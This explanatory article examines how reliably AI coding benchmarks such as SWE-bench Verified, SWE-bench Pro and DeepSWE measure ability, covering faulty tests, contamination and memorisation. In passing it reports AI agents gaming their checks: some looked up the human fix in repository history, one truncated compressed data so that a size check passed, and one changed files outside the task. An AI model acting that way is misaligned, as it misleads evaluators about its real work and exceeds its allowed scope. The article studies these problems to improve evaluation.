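Fable 5.1 was better than Fable 5 at some things, and someone who looked only at Pro would have missed most of the improvement. But the biggest gains were in scientific and engineering work, which is quite different from repairing an existing program. On FrontierCode, which is closer to Pro, the newer model did slightly worse because it more often changed files outside the task. Its ability to make ordinary repairs may therefore have stopped improving too. The table supports only the claim that a flat score on one benchmark doesn't show that a model has stopped improving in general.

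Developers have moved on to harder tests. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) compares eight models on five benchmarks, none of which is Verified or Pro. On one of the five, SWE Marathon, Grok 4.7 scored 7.9% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.1%.

For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) had engineers write 100 new tasks, with a median reference solution of 471 changed lines. Opus 5.5 scored 67.3%, GPT-6 Astra 63.7% and Fable 5.1 46.5%, while the weakest of the seven models scored about 32%. These scores include partial credit, so they aren't percentages of tasks solved. Pigott also selected tasks that were hard for current models, which helps keep scores below the maximum. Fable 5.1 can therefore score 81% on another coding benchmark and 47% on this one with no change in its ability.

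## Do the coding tests mark answers correctly?

Hidden tests can make two kinds of mistake. They can reject a correct patch, meaning one that does what the task asks without breaking anything else, or they can accept a wrong one. Suppose a system writes correct patches for a share *p* of the tasks, and the tests reject a share *a* of correct patches and accept a share *b* of wrong ones. Its score will then be

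s = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

If the tests accept 10% of wrong solutions and reject 10% of correct ones, a system that correctly solves 20% of the tasks scores 26%, and one that solves 90% scores 82%. Lenient tests therefore raise the scores of weak systems most, and overly strict tests lower the scores of strong systems most.

Strict tests can reject correct patches because programs can usually be repaired in more than one way. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 177 correct patches. Forty-five of them differed from the developers' own code, and some changed different parts of the program.

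### Two unfair rejections

Pylint is a tool that checks Python code, and it comes with a program called pyreverse that draws diagrams of the code's structure. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, the notes in Python code that say what kind of value a variable should hold. The human who fixed this put part of the work into a new function called `get_annotation`. The task (pylint 4551) never mentions that name, but its tests import the function:

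```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

If a patch solves the problem with a function of any other name, Python stops at this line with an error before running any of the tests in the file. The patch fails even if pyreverse now draws every diagram correctly.

The second example comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. Its function `nthroot_mod` finds numbers *x* for which xⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. If *a* is a multiple of *p*, x = 0 is always a solution, but the function missed it. The task (sympy 18199) describes only this fault. The human-written pull request also fixed two other issues and made the function work when *p* isn't a prime number. The tests cover all three issues, so a model that fixes only the fault described in the task fails.

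OpenAI first called the pylint tests "narrow" and the SymPy tests "wide". It later replaced "wide" with "underspecified prompts", which describes the fault better because two more sentences in the task would have made the SymPy tests fair.

### Is there a ceiling at 84%?

Both examples come from OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. OpenAI picked 138 tasks that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found material faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82. The tests were too narrow in about 49 of these and too wide in about 26, and the other seven had miscellaneous problems.

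The 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that were likely to be faulty. The other 362 were ones that o3 solved consistently, so their tests must accept at least one solution that a model can find. If none of those tasks is unfair, the faulty share of the benchmark is

0.594 × 138 / 500 ≈ 82 / 500 ≈ 16%

A system that solved every sound task and failed every faulty one would then score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, only 13 or 14 tasks lower, which helps explain why OpenAI thought the benchmark had little left to measure.

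Four months later, Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5%. It failed only 22 or 23 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 59 of the 82 that OpenAI had called faulty. A model could pass such tasks in several ways.

A model that passes the tests may have memorised the human fix, including any names the tests require. OpenAI suspected this of its model GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible.

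A model might also guess the name `get_annotation` in the pylint example by copying the project's naming habits, since the import line includes another function, `get_visibility`. With wide tests, a thorough programmer could notice the neighbouring faults in `nthroot_mod` and fix them without being asked.

Some of the 82 tasks may be less faulty than the audit implies. OpenAI described them as "extremely difficult or impossible", so a better model might be able to solve some of them honestly. OpenAI had also selected tasks that o3 did not consistently solve, so o3 may have solved some of them some of the time.

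A score above 84% therefore doesn't prove that a model memorised the answers. But a model that goes from 84% to 95% has probably become better at supplying details it wasn't given, whether from memory or by inference, and this may have little to do with how well it repairs software.

METR found far fewer unfair rejections. In a study of whether maintainers would accept AI-written code, it showed them 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. The maintainers would have accepted a failed patch for only one issue (3.7%).

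OpenAI looked for tasks whose tests could reject at least one correct solution, while METR examined particular patches that had failed. A patch can fail an unfair test and also be wrong. Maintainers also turn down correct patches for poor style, so METR's method misses some unfair rejections. Its 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check rather than a random draw, and all were for scikit-learn, Sphinx or pytest, with none for pylint or SymPy.

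These differences probably don't explain the whole gap. In METR's three projects, the models failed between about a third and two-thirds of the tasks. If 16% of those tasks had tests that no ordinary solution could pass, they would account for between a quarter and a half of the failures, or about 7 to 13 of the 27 issues. Maintainers found an acceptable patch on only one. Even allowing for wrong or untidy patches, this suggests that 16% is too high for these projects. But the sample is small. Even if the 27 issues had been chosen at random, the true share with an acceptable patch could plausibly have been as high as about 19%.

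Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified gives the organization's earlier estimate of a 5–10% error rate, which would put the highest achievable score between 90% and 95%. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "flawed".

### Wrong patches that pass

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified started from tasks that a model had trouble passing, so it could readily find tests that reject correct patches but was likely to miss tests that accept wrong ones. To find tests that are too lenient, researchers have to start from patches that passed.

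*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to check patches against their task descriptions. For each patch, an agent broke the task description into separate requirements, looked for one that the patch might violate, and wrote a test for it. The test counted only if the human reference solution passed it and the AI system's patch failed it. A second agent, using only the task description, then checked that the test demanded something the task had asked for. This check matters because a patch can differ from the human solution in unimportant ways.

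On SWE-bench Verified, the agents found that 61 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 805 passing patches (7.6%) violated a requirement. Counting these as failures lowers the model's score from 80.5% to 74.4%. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) describes an earlier study of three other systems in which the rate was nearly the same, at 7.8%.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, got a much higher figure after adding two kinds of tests. Some covered code that the existing tests never ran, and others were written to reject plausible but wrong patches that the researchers had invented. The stronger tests rejected 19.78% of the patches from the top 30 systems on the Verified leaderboard that had passed the original tests. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

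Some of these rejections may be unfair. Yao and colleagues point out that Yu's group took the expected results from the human fix rather than the task description. Yu's tests can therefore reject a patch for choices that the task left open, such as the exact wording of an error message. The true figure for Verified is probably nearer 8% than 20%, though the studies used different models and none examined the strongest ones of late 2026.

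### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI's advice to switch from Verified to SWE-bench Pro lasted only until July 2026, when it published an audit of Pro.

OpenAI began with an automated filter that checked the task descriptions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one, AI agents repeatedly ran the tests and inspected each project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. This pipeline classified 200 tasks as faulty, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own view before seeing the pipeline's analysis. They judged 249 tasks faulty, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate was that "about 30%" of the tasks were faulty.

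Both counts leave out any faults in the 445 tasks that the filter let through. Some faults make a task easier to pass, so subtracting 30% from 100% doesn't give a ceiling on scores. The engineers judged lenient tests to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the pipeline's figure was 4.1%. If all the other faulty tasks were impossible to pass, the ceiling would be about 75% by the engineers' count and 77% by the pipeline's. Claude Fable 5.1 has scored 81.2%, so some of those tasks can be passed.

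The day after OpenAI recommended Pro, an independent auditor urged people not to switch to it. The auditor had used Claude to help examine 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks, and reported that Pro was much worse than Verified and that its most common fault was lenient tests. For example, one task was to let people register on a website with an invitation and no email address. Both of its tests supplied an email address, so neither checked the new feature.

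The same auditor found a task whose tests require a wrong answer. Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, has an operator that should report whether a value is *not* in a list. Its developers first made the operator do the opposite, and the task's tests contain that mistake. The number 3 isn't in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so the operator should return "true", but the tests pass only if it returns "false". Flipt's developers later corrected the error, but a model that writes the operator correctly fails the task.

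OpenAI and this auditor probably disagree about the most common fault partly because they searched differently. OpenAI's filter used records of failed attempts, which help reveal where tests unfairly reject solutions. Someone who compares a random task's description with its tests is more likely to notice what the tests leave out. OpenAI's own engineers, who also formed their views from the task, tests and reference solution, flagged lenient tests more than twice as often as its pipeline did.

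### What happened when Scale repaired the tasks

Scale AI and Reflection AI have since revised SWE-Bench Pro. They repaired 391 of the original 731 tasks and discarded 89, which together make up 66% of the total (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*).

| Fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the task never states | 119 | 22 |
| Task contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
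| Task gives away part of the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Grading software or set-up decides the result | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

About two-thirds of Pro's tasks were repaired, but not all of them were necessarily broken. Most of the repairs to the grading set-up were technical changes, such as running only the relevant tests instead of a project's whole collection, and many may never have affected a result. Excluding the 228 tasks that needed only this kind of repair leaves 252, or 34% of the benchmark. That is almost the same as the share OpenAI's engineers found, although the two groups may not have picked the same tasks.

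The engineers repairing the tasks corrected the descriptions but didn't change tests to agree with them. In one task, a program had to list the applications installed on a Mac. If it couldn't read an application's name, the tests expected "Sample", but two AI systems followed the instructions and returned "Sample.app". The engineers added to the description that the program should remove the ".app" ending. After each such edit, a second engineer who hadn't seen the original task or the human fix wrote a solution from the new description, and the edit stayed only if that solution passed the tests.

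Scores rose sharply on V2. Fable 5.1 failed about 137 of the 731 tasks in Anthropic's run on the original version, but only six of the 642 in V2. Even if it had also failed all 89 discarded tasks, it would have scored about 87% on the full set, well above its original 81.2%.

Most of Fable's apparent remaining weakness on Pro was therefore probably due to the tasks. The different set-ups used in the two runs may also have contributed, as may the clearer descriptions, which make some tasks easier. Models may also remember the solutions, which rewording the tasks cannot prevent. But of 27 tasks whose instructions the engineers had repaired, 18 had been solved by no system tested on the old version, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18. It is unlikely that the models learned to do precisely those tasks in the meantime.

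A second group has published its own repaired version, SWE-Bench Pro Verified. According to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), the group revised 102 tasks that people had publicly reported as faulty, 75 of them because the tests required details such as exact strings or orderings.

### Datacurve's rival benchmark

The start-up Datacurve released a competing benchmark, DeepSWE, in May 2026, along with an audit comparing it with Pro. VentureBeat notes that Datacurve has commercial interests, and the company benefits if people trust its benchmark over Scale's. Scale isn't neutral about Pro either, since it provides evaluation services to the labs whose models it ranks.

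Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE, and ran ten model configurations three times on each task, for 900 runs per benchmark. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem. VentureBeat reports that SWE-bench Pro's tests accepted wrong patches "8.5% of the time" and rejected correct ones "24 percent of the time". The figures for DeepSWE were 0.3% and 1.1%.

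The 8.5% and 24% must both be shares of all the reviewed runs, although this wording suggests that 8.5% is a share of the wrong patches and 24% a share of the correct ones. If they were shares of those separate groups, the overall error rate would be a weighted average of the two and could not exceed 24%. Datacurve's overall error rate for Pro was 32%, which is about the sum of 8.5% and 24%.

If Datacurve's judge was right, SWE-bench Pro's tests passed wrong patches in 8.5% of all runs in the sample and failed correct ones in 24%, so the true success rate was 15.5 points higher than the tests indicated. If the tests passed 50 of every 100 runs, for example, then 8.5 of the 50 passing patches were wrong (17%), 24 of the 50 failing patches were correct (48%), and the true success rate was 65.5%.

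The 900 runs are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they cover only 30 tasks. With 30 runs per task, as few as eight tasks with impossible tests could produce all the unfair rejections. Eight out of 30 is 27%, which agrees well with OpenAI's audit.

Datacurve also found that models passed some tasks by looking up the human fix instead of writing their own. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 looked it up in the project's stored history in more than 12% of their reviewed runs on SWE-bench Pro, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 did so in none of theirs. DeepSWE leaves out the project's later history.

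### How DeepSWE's tests differ

SWE-bench and SWE-bench Pro reuse tests that developers wrote to check their own fixes. Those developers had no reason to make the tests work with anyone else's fixes. Datacurve instead had people write 113 new tasks for 91 open-source projects, along with tests specifically for grading. Epoch AI describes these tests as checking observable behaviour rather than a particular implementation.

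If the pylint task had been part of DeepSWE, the test would presumably run pyreverse on a small piece of code and look for the type in the resulting diagram. The names the model gave its functions wouldn't matter. According to Datacurve's *DeepSWE* documentation, the grading never uses the reference solution, which is included only for reviewers to check.

DeepSWE's tasks are also larger than Pro's. Reference solutions add 668 lines on average, compared with 120 for Pro, while the descriptions are less than half as long. At launch, GPT-5.5 led with 70% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 54%. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on Pro and zero on DeepSWE. VentureBeat suggests that weaker models had been overperforming on easier and possibly contaminated benchmarks, but a small model could also fail every DeepSWE task because the tasks require much more code.

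### Faults in DeepSWE

Within a week of the launch, Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, checked whether each of the 113 reference solutions passed its own tests. At first they all failed because Kim's computer lacked a piece of software. After Kim installed it, four still failed, even when Kim ran each one alone. This basic check took less than an hour and cost less than a dollar, so Datacurve could easily have done it before the release.

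Kim didn't establish the cause. The tasks could be broken, the tests could be unreliable, or other software that the projects depend on could have changed. A couple of weeks later, Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) fixed problems caused by such software changes and removed unreliable tests, but it is unclear whether this repaired the four tasks. Most scores changed by only a few points, and the largest change was Gemini 3.5 Flash's rise from 28% to 37%.

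Yao and colleagues raised a more serious objection in October. They applied their search for violated requirements to passing patches on several benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Runs | Passing | Passing but wrong | Share of passes | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1,000 | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 1,462 | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 15.0% |
| DeepSWE | 6,236 | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 19.9% |

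The last column is directly comparable with Datacurve's results. For Pro, Yao's group found that wrong patches passed in 15% of runs, while Datacurve found 8.5%. For DeepSWE, the figures are 19.9% and 0.3%. Sampling error can't explain a difference that large, so the two groups must have used different standards for what counts as wrong.

One patch that Yao and colleagues rejected had passed the tests for a task involving compressed snapshots of a program's memory. The tests checked only that one snapshot was smaller than another. The model met that condition by cutting bytes off the end of the compressed data, which left a file that nobody could decompress.

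The other task was to let a programming language assign values to list positions at regular intervals, including in reverse order. One model's patch worked unless the programmer assigned a list to itself. Reversing 1, 2, 3, 4 this way should give 4, 3, 2, 1, but the patch would give 1, 2, 2, 1 because it overwrote the list while still reading from it. This is a real bug, but many programmers would say the patch basically did the job and needed one more correction.

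If a single bug like this makes a patch wrong, longer tasks will nearly always look worse, because they have more requirements for a model to miss. This may explain much of the difference between Verified and DeepSWE. The DeepSWE runs also came from several models, while those on Verified and Pro all came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

The exact rate is also uncertain because AI agents made all the judgments. Yao and colleagues also tried reusing each new test on every other patch for the same task. This rejected 1,822 of the passing DeepSWE patches, but their full method rejected only half of those. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to vague task descriptions, which are more likely in a benchmark that keeps its descriptions short.

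Yao and colleagues' method removes wrong patches that passed but never restores correct patches that failed, which is another reason their corrected score for DeepSWE, 25.8% instead of 45.7%, is probably too low. This may make little difference on DeepSWE if Datacurve is right that the benchmark's tests seldom reject correct work. It matters a lot on Pro, where Yao and colleagues lower GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 51.4% to 36.4%, although Datacurve's figures imply that Pro's scores are already too low.

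Behaviour-based tests seem to have fixed the problem with the pylint task but not the one with the truncated snapshot. Even if tests accept any working design, someone has to decide in advance which behaviour to test, and a 668-line change has a lot of behaviour.

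## Have the models already seen the answers?

A model that has memorized the human-written fix can pass even an unfair test, so contamination can both raise scores and make faulty tasks harder to notice.

A model's training data may include the task itself, with the issue and the fix that closed it, or only related material, such as release notes or a later copy of the project that contains the fix. The system may also find the answer during the test. Outsiders can rarely tell what was in the training data, because developers of the leading models don't publish it.

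If a model can reach the answers during a test, the fault is in the set-up, and testers can correct it. CAIS has blocked access to the answers it found within reach in SWE-bench Pro, but warns that its fixes may be incomplete and that other copies of the benchmark may lack them. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its rankings. The current version of the firm's coding index includes neither, according to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. It is unclear how much the reachable answers contributed to the decision to drop Pro, which also had faulty tests.

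### Asking models to recite the fix

OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each SWE-bench Verified task. GPT-5 received the task description, the human fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details that GPT-5 hadn't supplied. It could vary its questions and write the opening words of the other model's reply. A judge model rated how much new information each reply contained, and for the strongest cases another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away.

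All three models reproduced some fixes or task descriptions. OpenAI published an example for each, and the examples aren't equally convincing.

Gemini's response is the strongest evidence that a model had already seen the answer. It received only the task number for a bug that let Django usernames end in a line break. Django marked the end of a valid name with `$`, which in Python also matches just before a final line break. The fix replaces it with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end. Gemini gave the right file, the new code and the correct line numbers, which it could hardly have guessed.

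Claude reproduced a comment from Astropy, an astronomy library, word for word. But the human fix deleted that comment and the code below it, so both were in the project before the fix, where any system taking the test can read them. GPT-5 had also given Claude the subject of the fix. The example shows that Claude had learned Astropy's code, but it is weaker evidence that Claude had seen the answer.

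GPT-5.2 received part of an issue's title and wrote the two lines that fix Django's login function. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but the model put the lines too early in the function, so this version would probably fail the task.

OpenAI didn't report how many of the 500 tasks each model could recite. Its method can also miss memorized material that its questions don't trigger. OpenAI's questioning also found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI had introduced as using code that models "have not yet seen". The cases there were rarer and milder, and no model recited a complete fix.

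Success on a task that should be nearly impossible is another warning sign. GPT-5.2 solved 31 such tasks, including one whose tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the issue doesn't explicitly specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had perhaps added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. It could have learned this from release notes without seeing the issue or the fix.

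This evidence is more relevant to the score than a recitation because it comes from an ordinary attempt at the task, in which nobody prompted the model to recall anything. But testers will detect memorization only when a model happens to write down what it has memorized.

### Naming the file without seeing the code

Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models a project's name and the text of an issue, and asked which file needed changing. The models couldn't see the code or even a list of files. The best on SWE-bench Verified was OpenAI's o3:

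| Source of the issues | Correct file named by o3 | Leaving out issues that mention file paths or imports |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% |
| The rest of SWE-bench | 69% | 63% |
| Mostly newer issues from the same projects | 59% | 50% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 55% | 47% |

These figures come from the paper's charts and don't quite match its text, where Liang and colleagues write that no model exceeded 53% on the other projects. Either way, the gap is about 20 points, which they take as a sign that the models have memorized the benchmark.

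Some of the gap could have other causes. Reviewers picked the Verified tasks partly because the issues were clear, and a clear issue makes the right file easier to guess. File names also give a lot away. A programmer who had never seen Django might well guess that a fault in checking usernames was in `validators.py`. *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization* (2026) reports that hiding the real file paths reduced one model's success at finding the right file from 62.3% to 42.0%.

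A follow-up study made the gap look much larger. Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, asked two Claude models to name the files to be changed in Verified and two other collections, BeetleBox and SWE-rebench. The results for Claude 3.5 were:

| Collection | All files, from the issue alone | At least one file, from the issue alone | At least one file, with a file list |
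|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65% | 73% | 84% |
| BeetleBox | 12% | 43% | 69% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17% | 35% | 87% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 12% | 34% | 74% |

Claude's success rate on Verified was about five times its rate on BeetleBox when it had to name every file changed by the fix (first column), but only 1.7 times when one correct file was enough. The first two figures for Verified are close together, so most of its fixes probably change only one file, which makes naming every file much easier.

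The last column is closer to a real test, in which the system can look through the project. There Claude did slightly better on the January 2025 tasks than on Verified, and Verified's lead over the other two sets was smaller than before. Remembering where a file is seems to help much less once the model can see the list of files. Prathifkumar and colleagues say that the models had too little information to solve the problem by reasoning, but a score of 43% on BeetleBox suggests that a good guess often works.

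Liang and colleagues also tested whether models remembered code. They showed models the lines just before each change in the human fix and asked them to continue. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reproduced at least one change exactly on 12% of Verified tasks, and Claude Opus 4 did so on 32%. They did not report this figure for newer tasks. About a third of Verified fixes change only a line or two, so some of these matches may be guesses.

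In a further test, the models had to rewrite whole functions that had been deleted. On SWE-bench Verified, 34.9% of the five-token sequences in Claude Opus 4's versions matched the repaired function, compared with 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects. But a function is usually almost the same before and after a fix. The Claude models' versions matched the repaired function only a few percentage points more than the faulty one, so most of the matching text was probably code that a system can read anyway when it takes the benchmark.

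### Disguising the project

Another way to test for memorization is to make a familiar project look unfamiliar. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) renamed files, functions and classes, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. They also reworded the issues, reordered the code near the bug and rewrote parts of it, checking that the bug remained and everything else still worked.

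| Model | Original tasks solved | Disguised tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage) | 56.7% | 42.3% |

Renaming caused most of the drop in scores, lowering them by 6 to 7.4 points by itself in the three models for which the researchers tested it separately. Rewording the issue lowered scores by two points at most. In the two models whose behaviour the researchers analysed in detail, more than 80% of the extra steps were spent navigating the project. On one Django task, a system needed 217 steps instead of 37 to produce the same patch.

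Renaming could also hurt a model that had never seen the project, since replacing "QuerySet" with "LedgerSuite" removes a clue to what the class is for. To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise, which suggests that the disguise itself does little harm. But if the disguise had reduced the model's successes by the same proportion as on Verified, it would have solved only four or five fewer tasks, a loss that chance could have hidden.

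The experiment also can't separate memory of a particular fix from familiarity with the project. A person who has worked on Django for years would also be slower in a disguised copy of it. A model's familiarity with Django helps users who work on Django, but it won't help a company whose code is private.

### Looking for repeated answers

*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) proposes giving a model the same task in several separate sessions. Its answers should vary if it works them out afresh, but not if it remembers one. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern when comparing contaminated models with clean ones. The contaminated models' answers converged on a single path for leaked questions but varied for others.

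The method is likely to raise false alarms on easy bugs. If there is only one sensible one-line repair, a competent model will write it every time without having seen it.

*SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes reorganising code and writing tests, instead compares successful answers with the human solutions. Claude Opus 4.7's reorganised code scored 0.10 and 0.16 on two measures of similarity, far below what copying would produce. This is good evidence against word-for-word recitation, but a model could still reproduce the idea behind a memorised solution in different code.

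### Comparing old problems with new ones

A model can't have trained on a problem written after its training data ended. LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, therefore records when each problem appeared. Suppose a model's training data ends in March, and it solves 60% of the problems from before then but 40% of those from after. If the two sets are equally hard, memorization is the most likely explanation for the difference.

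*Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (Jha and Jha, 2026) reports that LiveCodeBench's developers found that leading models did markedly worse on new problems and attributed this to memorisation. Comparing scores on old and new problems doesn't require access to the training data or a judgement about what a model remembered. But it works only if the new problems are no harder than the old ones, and contest organisers may make their problems harder as contestants and AI systems improve.

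The evidence from SWE-bench itself is older and weaker. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) quotes the original SWE-bench paper's finding that "difficulty does not correlate with issue resolution date" as a reason to think contamination has a limited effect. But the best model in the original paper solved only about 2% of the tasks, which left few successes to compare. The finding also dates from 2023, so it is weak evidence about newer models that can recite fixes.

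### How much does memory add to a score?

Memorizing a fix raises a model's score only if the model remembers the code change itself, recalls it when given only the issue and the old code, and couldn't have fixed the bug without it. So a model's ability to recite a fix doesn't necessarily mean that memorization raised its score.

If a model remembers the fix for a share *r* of the tasks, and would have solved a share *q* of those anyway, memory adds at most

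r(1 − q)

to its score. Claude Opus 4 reproduced part of the fix on 32% of Verified tasks. If it could have solved 70% of those by itself, remembering these fixes would have added at most about 10 points. The true figure would be lower if the fixes it remembered were mostly easy ones. It could also be higher, since a model may remember how to fix a bug without remembering the wording.

Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, tried to estimate the effect by removing tasks whose fixes a model had probably seen. They reasoned that model developers usually train on recent copies of software projects, which contain old fixes as ordinary code. Their method therefore checks whether a model was trained on the project and whether the fix was still in the code when the training data ended.

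For the first check, the method shows the model pieces of code that end just before a rare word used repeatedly in the project. If the model would guess such a word with probability P₀ without having seen the project, the probability of at least *k* correct answers out of *n* is

p = Σ C(n, i) P₀ⁱ (1 − P₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

With P₀ = 0.08, for example, a model that hadn't seen the project would get six or more out of 20 right only about 0.4% of the time. The second check compares the fix with the project's code at the training cutoff. If they look different, it runs the task's tests to see whether the later code does the same job.

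The method was accurate on three open models whose training data is known. Every closed model the researchers examined appeared to have been trained on the benchmark's projects, which isn't surprising for such popular software. So in practice, whether the researchers removed a task depended on dates and on whether the fix had survived.

The remaining tasks were harder on average. For the strongest models, tasks that would take an engineer one to four hours made up 14% of the remaining tasks (25 of 174), compared with 8% of the full benchmark (42 of 500). The last column below adjusts for this by weighting each difficulty level as in the full benchmark.

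| Model in the system | All 500 tasks | Remaining tasks | Remaining tasks, original mix of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 22.4% | 12.9% | 15.0% |
| Claude 3.7 (2025) | 63.2% | 53.9% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 71.8% | 64.4% | 67.7% |
| Claude 4 (2025) | 76.8% | 70.1% | 73.9% |
| Doubao-Seed (2025) | 78.8% | 74.7% | 77.6% |

The adjustment lowers the 2025 models' scores by about one to six points and GPT-4's by about seven, a third of its score. The smaller losses could be due to chance, because only 149 to 174 tasks remained for the 2025 models. Wu and colleagues emphasise that the top ten systems' success rates fell by more than 20% on tasks that take one to four hours, but at most 25 of those tasks remained. The leading system solved 19 of the original 42 and nine of the remaining 25, so two or three more successes would have eliminated the drop.

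These estimates could also be too low. A remaining task could be contaminated, since the model may have been trained on a discussion of the issue or an earlier copy of the project that still contained the fix.

Liang and colleagues found that newer Claude models reproduced more code from memory, while Wu and colleagues found that contamination affected newer models' scores less. Both findings can be true, because a stronger model may remember more fixes but also be able to solve more problems without them.

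A model that has seen an answer can still fail the problem. Wu and colleagues studied 30 tasks that the top ten systems all failed even though their models had probably seen the fixes. In 16 of them, the systems looked for the bug in the wrong place. Jha and Jha tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on contest problems that had been public since before its training data ended, and it solved only 28.6% of the hardest group.

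The most direct way to measure the effect would be to train the same model twice, with and without the benchmark's answers, and compare the scores. Hou and colleagues had such pairs, but for older models and school mathematics. No developer seems to have published this comparison for a leading model on SWE-bench, and the estimates above don't cover the models that scored about 95% on Verified in 2026. There is much better evidence that those models have seen some of the answers than there is about how many points this added to their scores.

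Developers can try to remove the effect of memorisation themselves. According to *SWE Atlas*, Anthropic screened SWE-bench tasks for signs of it when it released Claude Opus 4.7 and left the flagged tasks out of its headline scores. This is sensible, but the reliability of those scores depends on how well the screening works.

Hou and colleagues warn that correcting for contamination can produce the right average score even when the correction fails on every question. Suppose an uncontaminated model solves each of two questions half the time. After correction, a contaminated model might solve the first 90% of the time and the second 10%. Its average is also 50%, but the correction has removed too little of the effect of memorization on the first question and suppressed real ability on the second.

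### Tests that models can't have seen

A live contest such as the IMO or ICPC is the simplest protection against models having already seen the answers, but it supplies only a handful of problems a year. SWE-rebench regularly adds recent software repairs, which gives testers many more tasks. Each batch is safe only until developers collect the next round of training data, and scores from different batches aren't directly comparable because the tasks change.

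GPT-5.4-mini solved 47% of SWE-bench Verified but only 17% of the SWE-rebench tasks from March 2026. Contamination probably explains only part of the difference, because the model still solved 36% of the disguised Verified tasks. The SWE-rebench tasks are probably harder as well.

Private tasks stay out of training data longer than public ones, and SWE-bench Pro has a private set taken from start-ups' code. However, outsiders can't check whether private tests are fair, whereas public access let auditors find faults in about a third of Pro's public tasks. Testing a closed model also usually means sending the tasks to its developer's computers, so the testers must trust the developer not to keep them for training.

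OpenAI recommends protecting published benchmarks with passwords and adding "canary strings", unusual text that lets developers find the files and filter them out of training data. These measures protect the benchmark's own files, but they can't do much to keep a fix out of training data once it is part of Django, which anyone can download.

*LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) proposes a sealed exam. Organisers would announce the rules in advance, but not the problems or even the types of problem. Developers would commit to a fixed version of their model before anyone outside the committee saw the problems. The organisers would then run every entry in the same scaffold and publish the problems, marking code and results for inspection.

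The organisers would also encrypt the problems beforehand and publish a short code computed from the encrypted file. If anyone changed the file, the code would no longer match. Normally, people who wrote problems couldn't enter models in the same round.

In a sealed exam, a company would also have to commit to one version of its model in advance, so it couldn't test several and pick the best. New tasks alone don't prevent this. Cruz and Aji cite a study of Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, which found that one company could test as many as 27 private versions before releasing the best.

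The proposal is better suited to an occasional check than to everyday testing, because experts would have to write good new problems for every round, as problems are no longer secret once published. Companies that won't hand over their models could enter through an online connection, but the organisers would then have to trust them not to switch versions.

### When a new problem is an old one

Even a secret problem can rest on a familiar idea. Suppose contestants must prove that, from any 17 bags of coins, they can choose nine whose total can be shared equally among nine people. This is the case *n* = 9 of a theorem that Paul Erdős, Abraham Ginzburg and Abraham Ziv proved in 1961: among any 2*n* − 1 whole numbers, some *n* have a sum divisible by *n*. If the wording is new, a search of the training data for it would find nothing, but a model that has learned the theorem has most of the answer.

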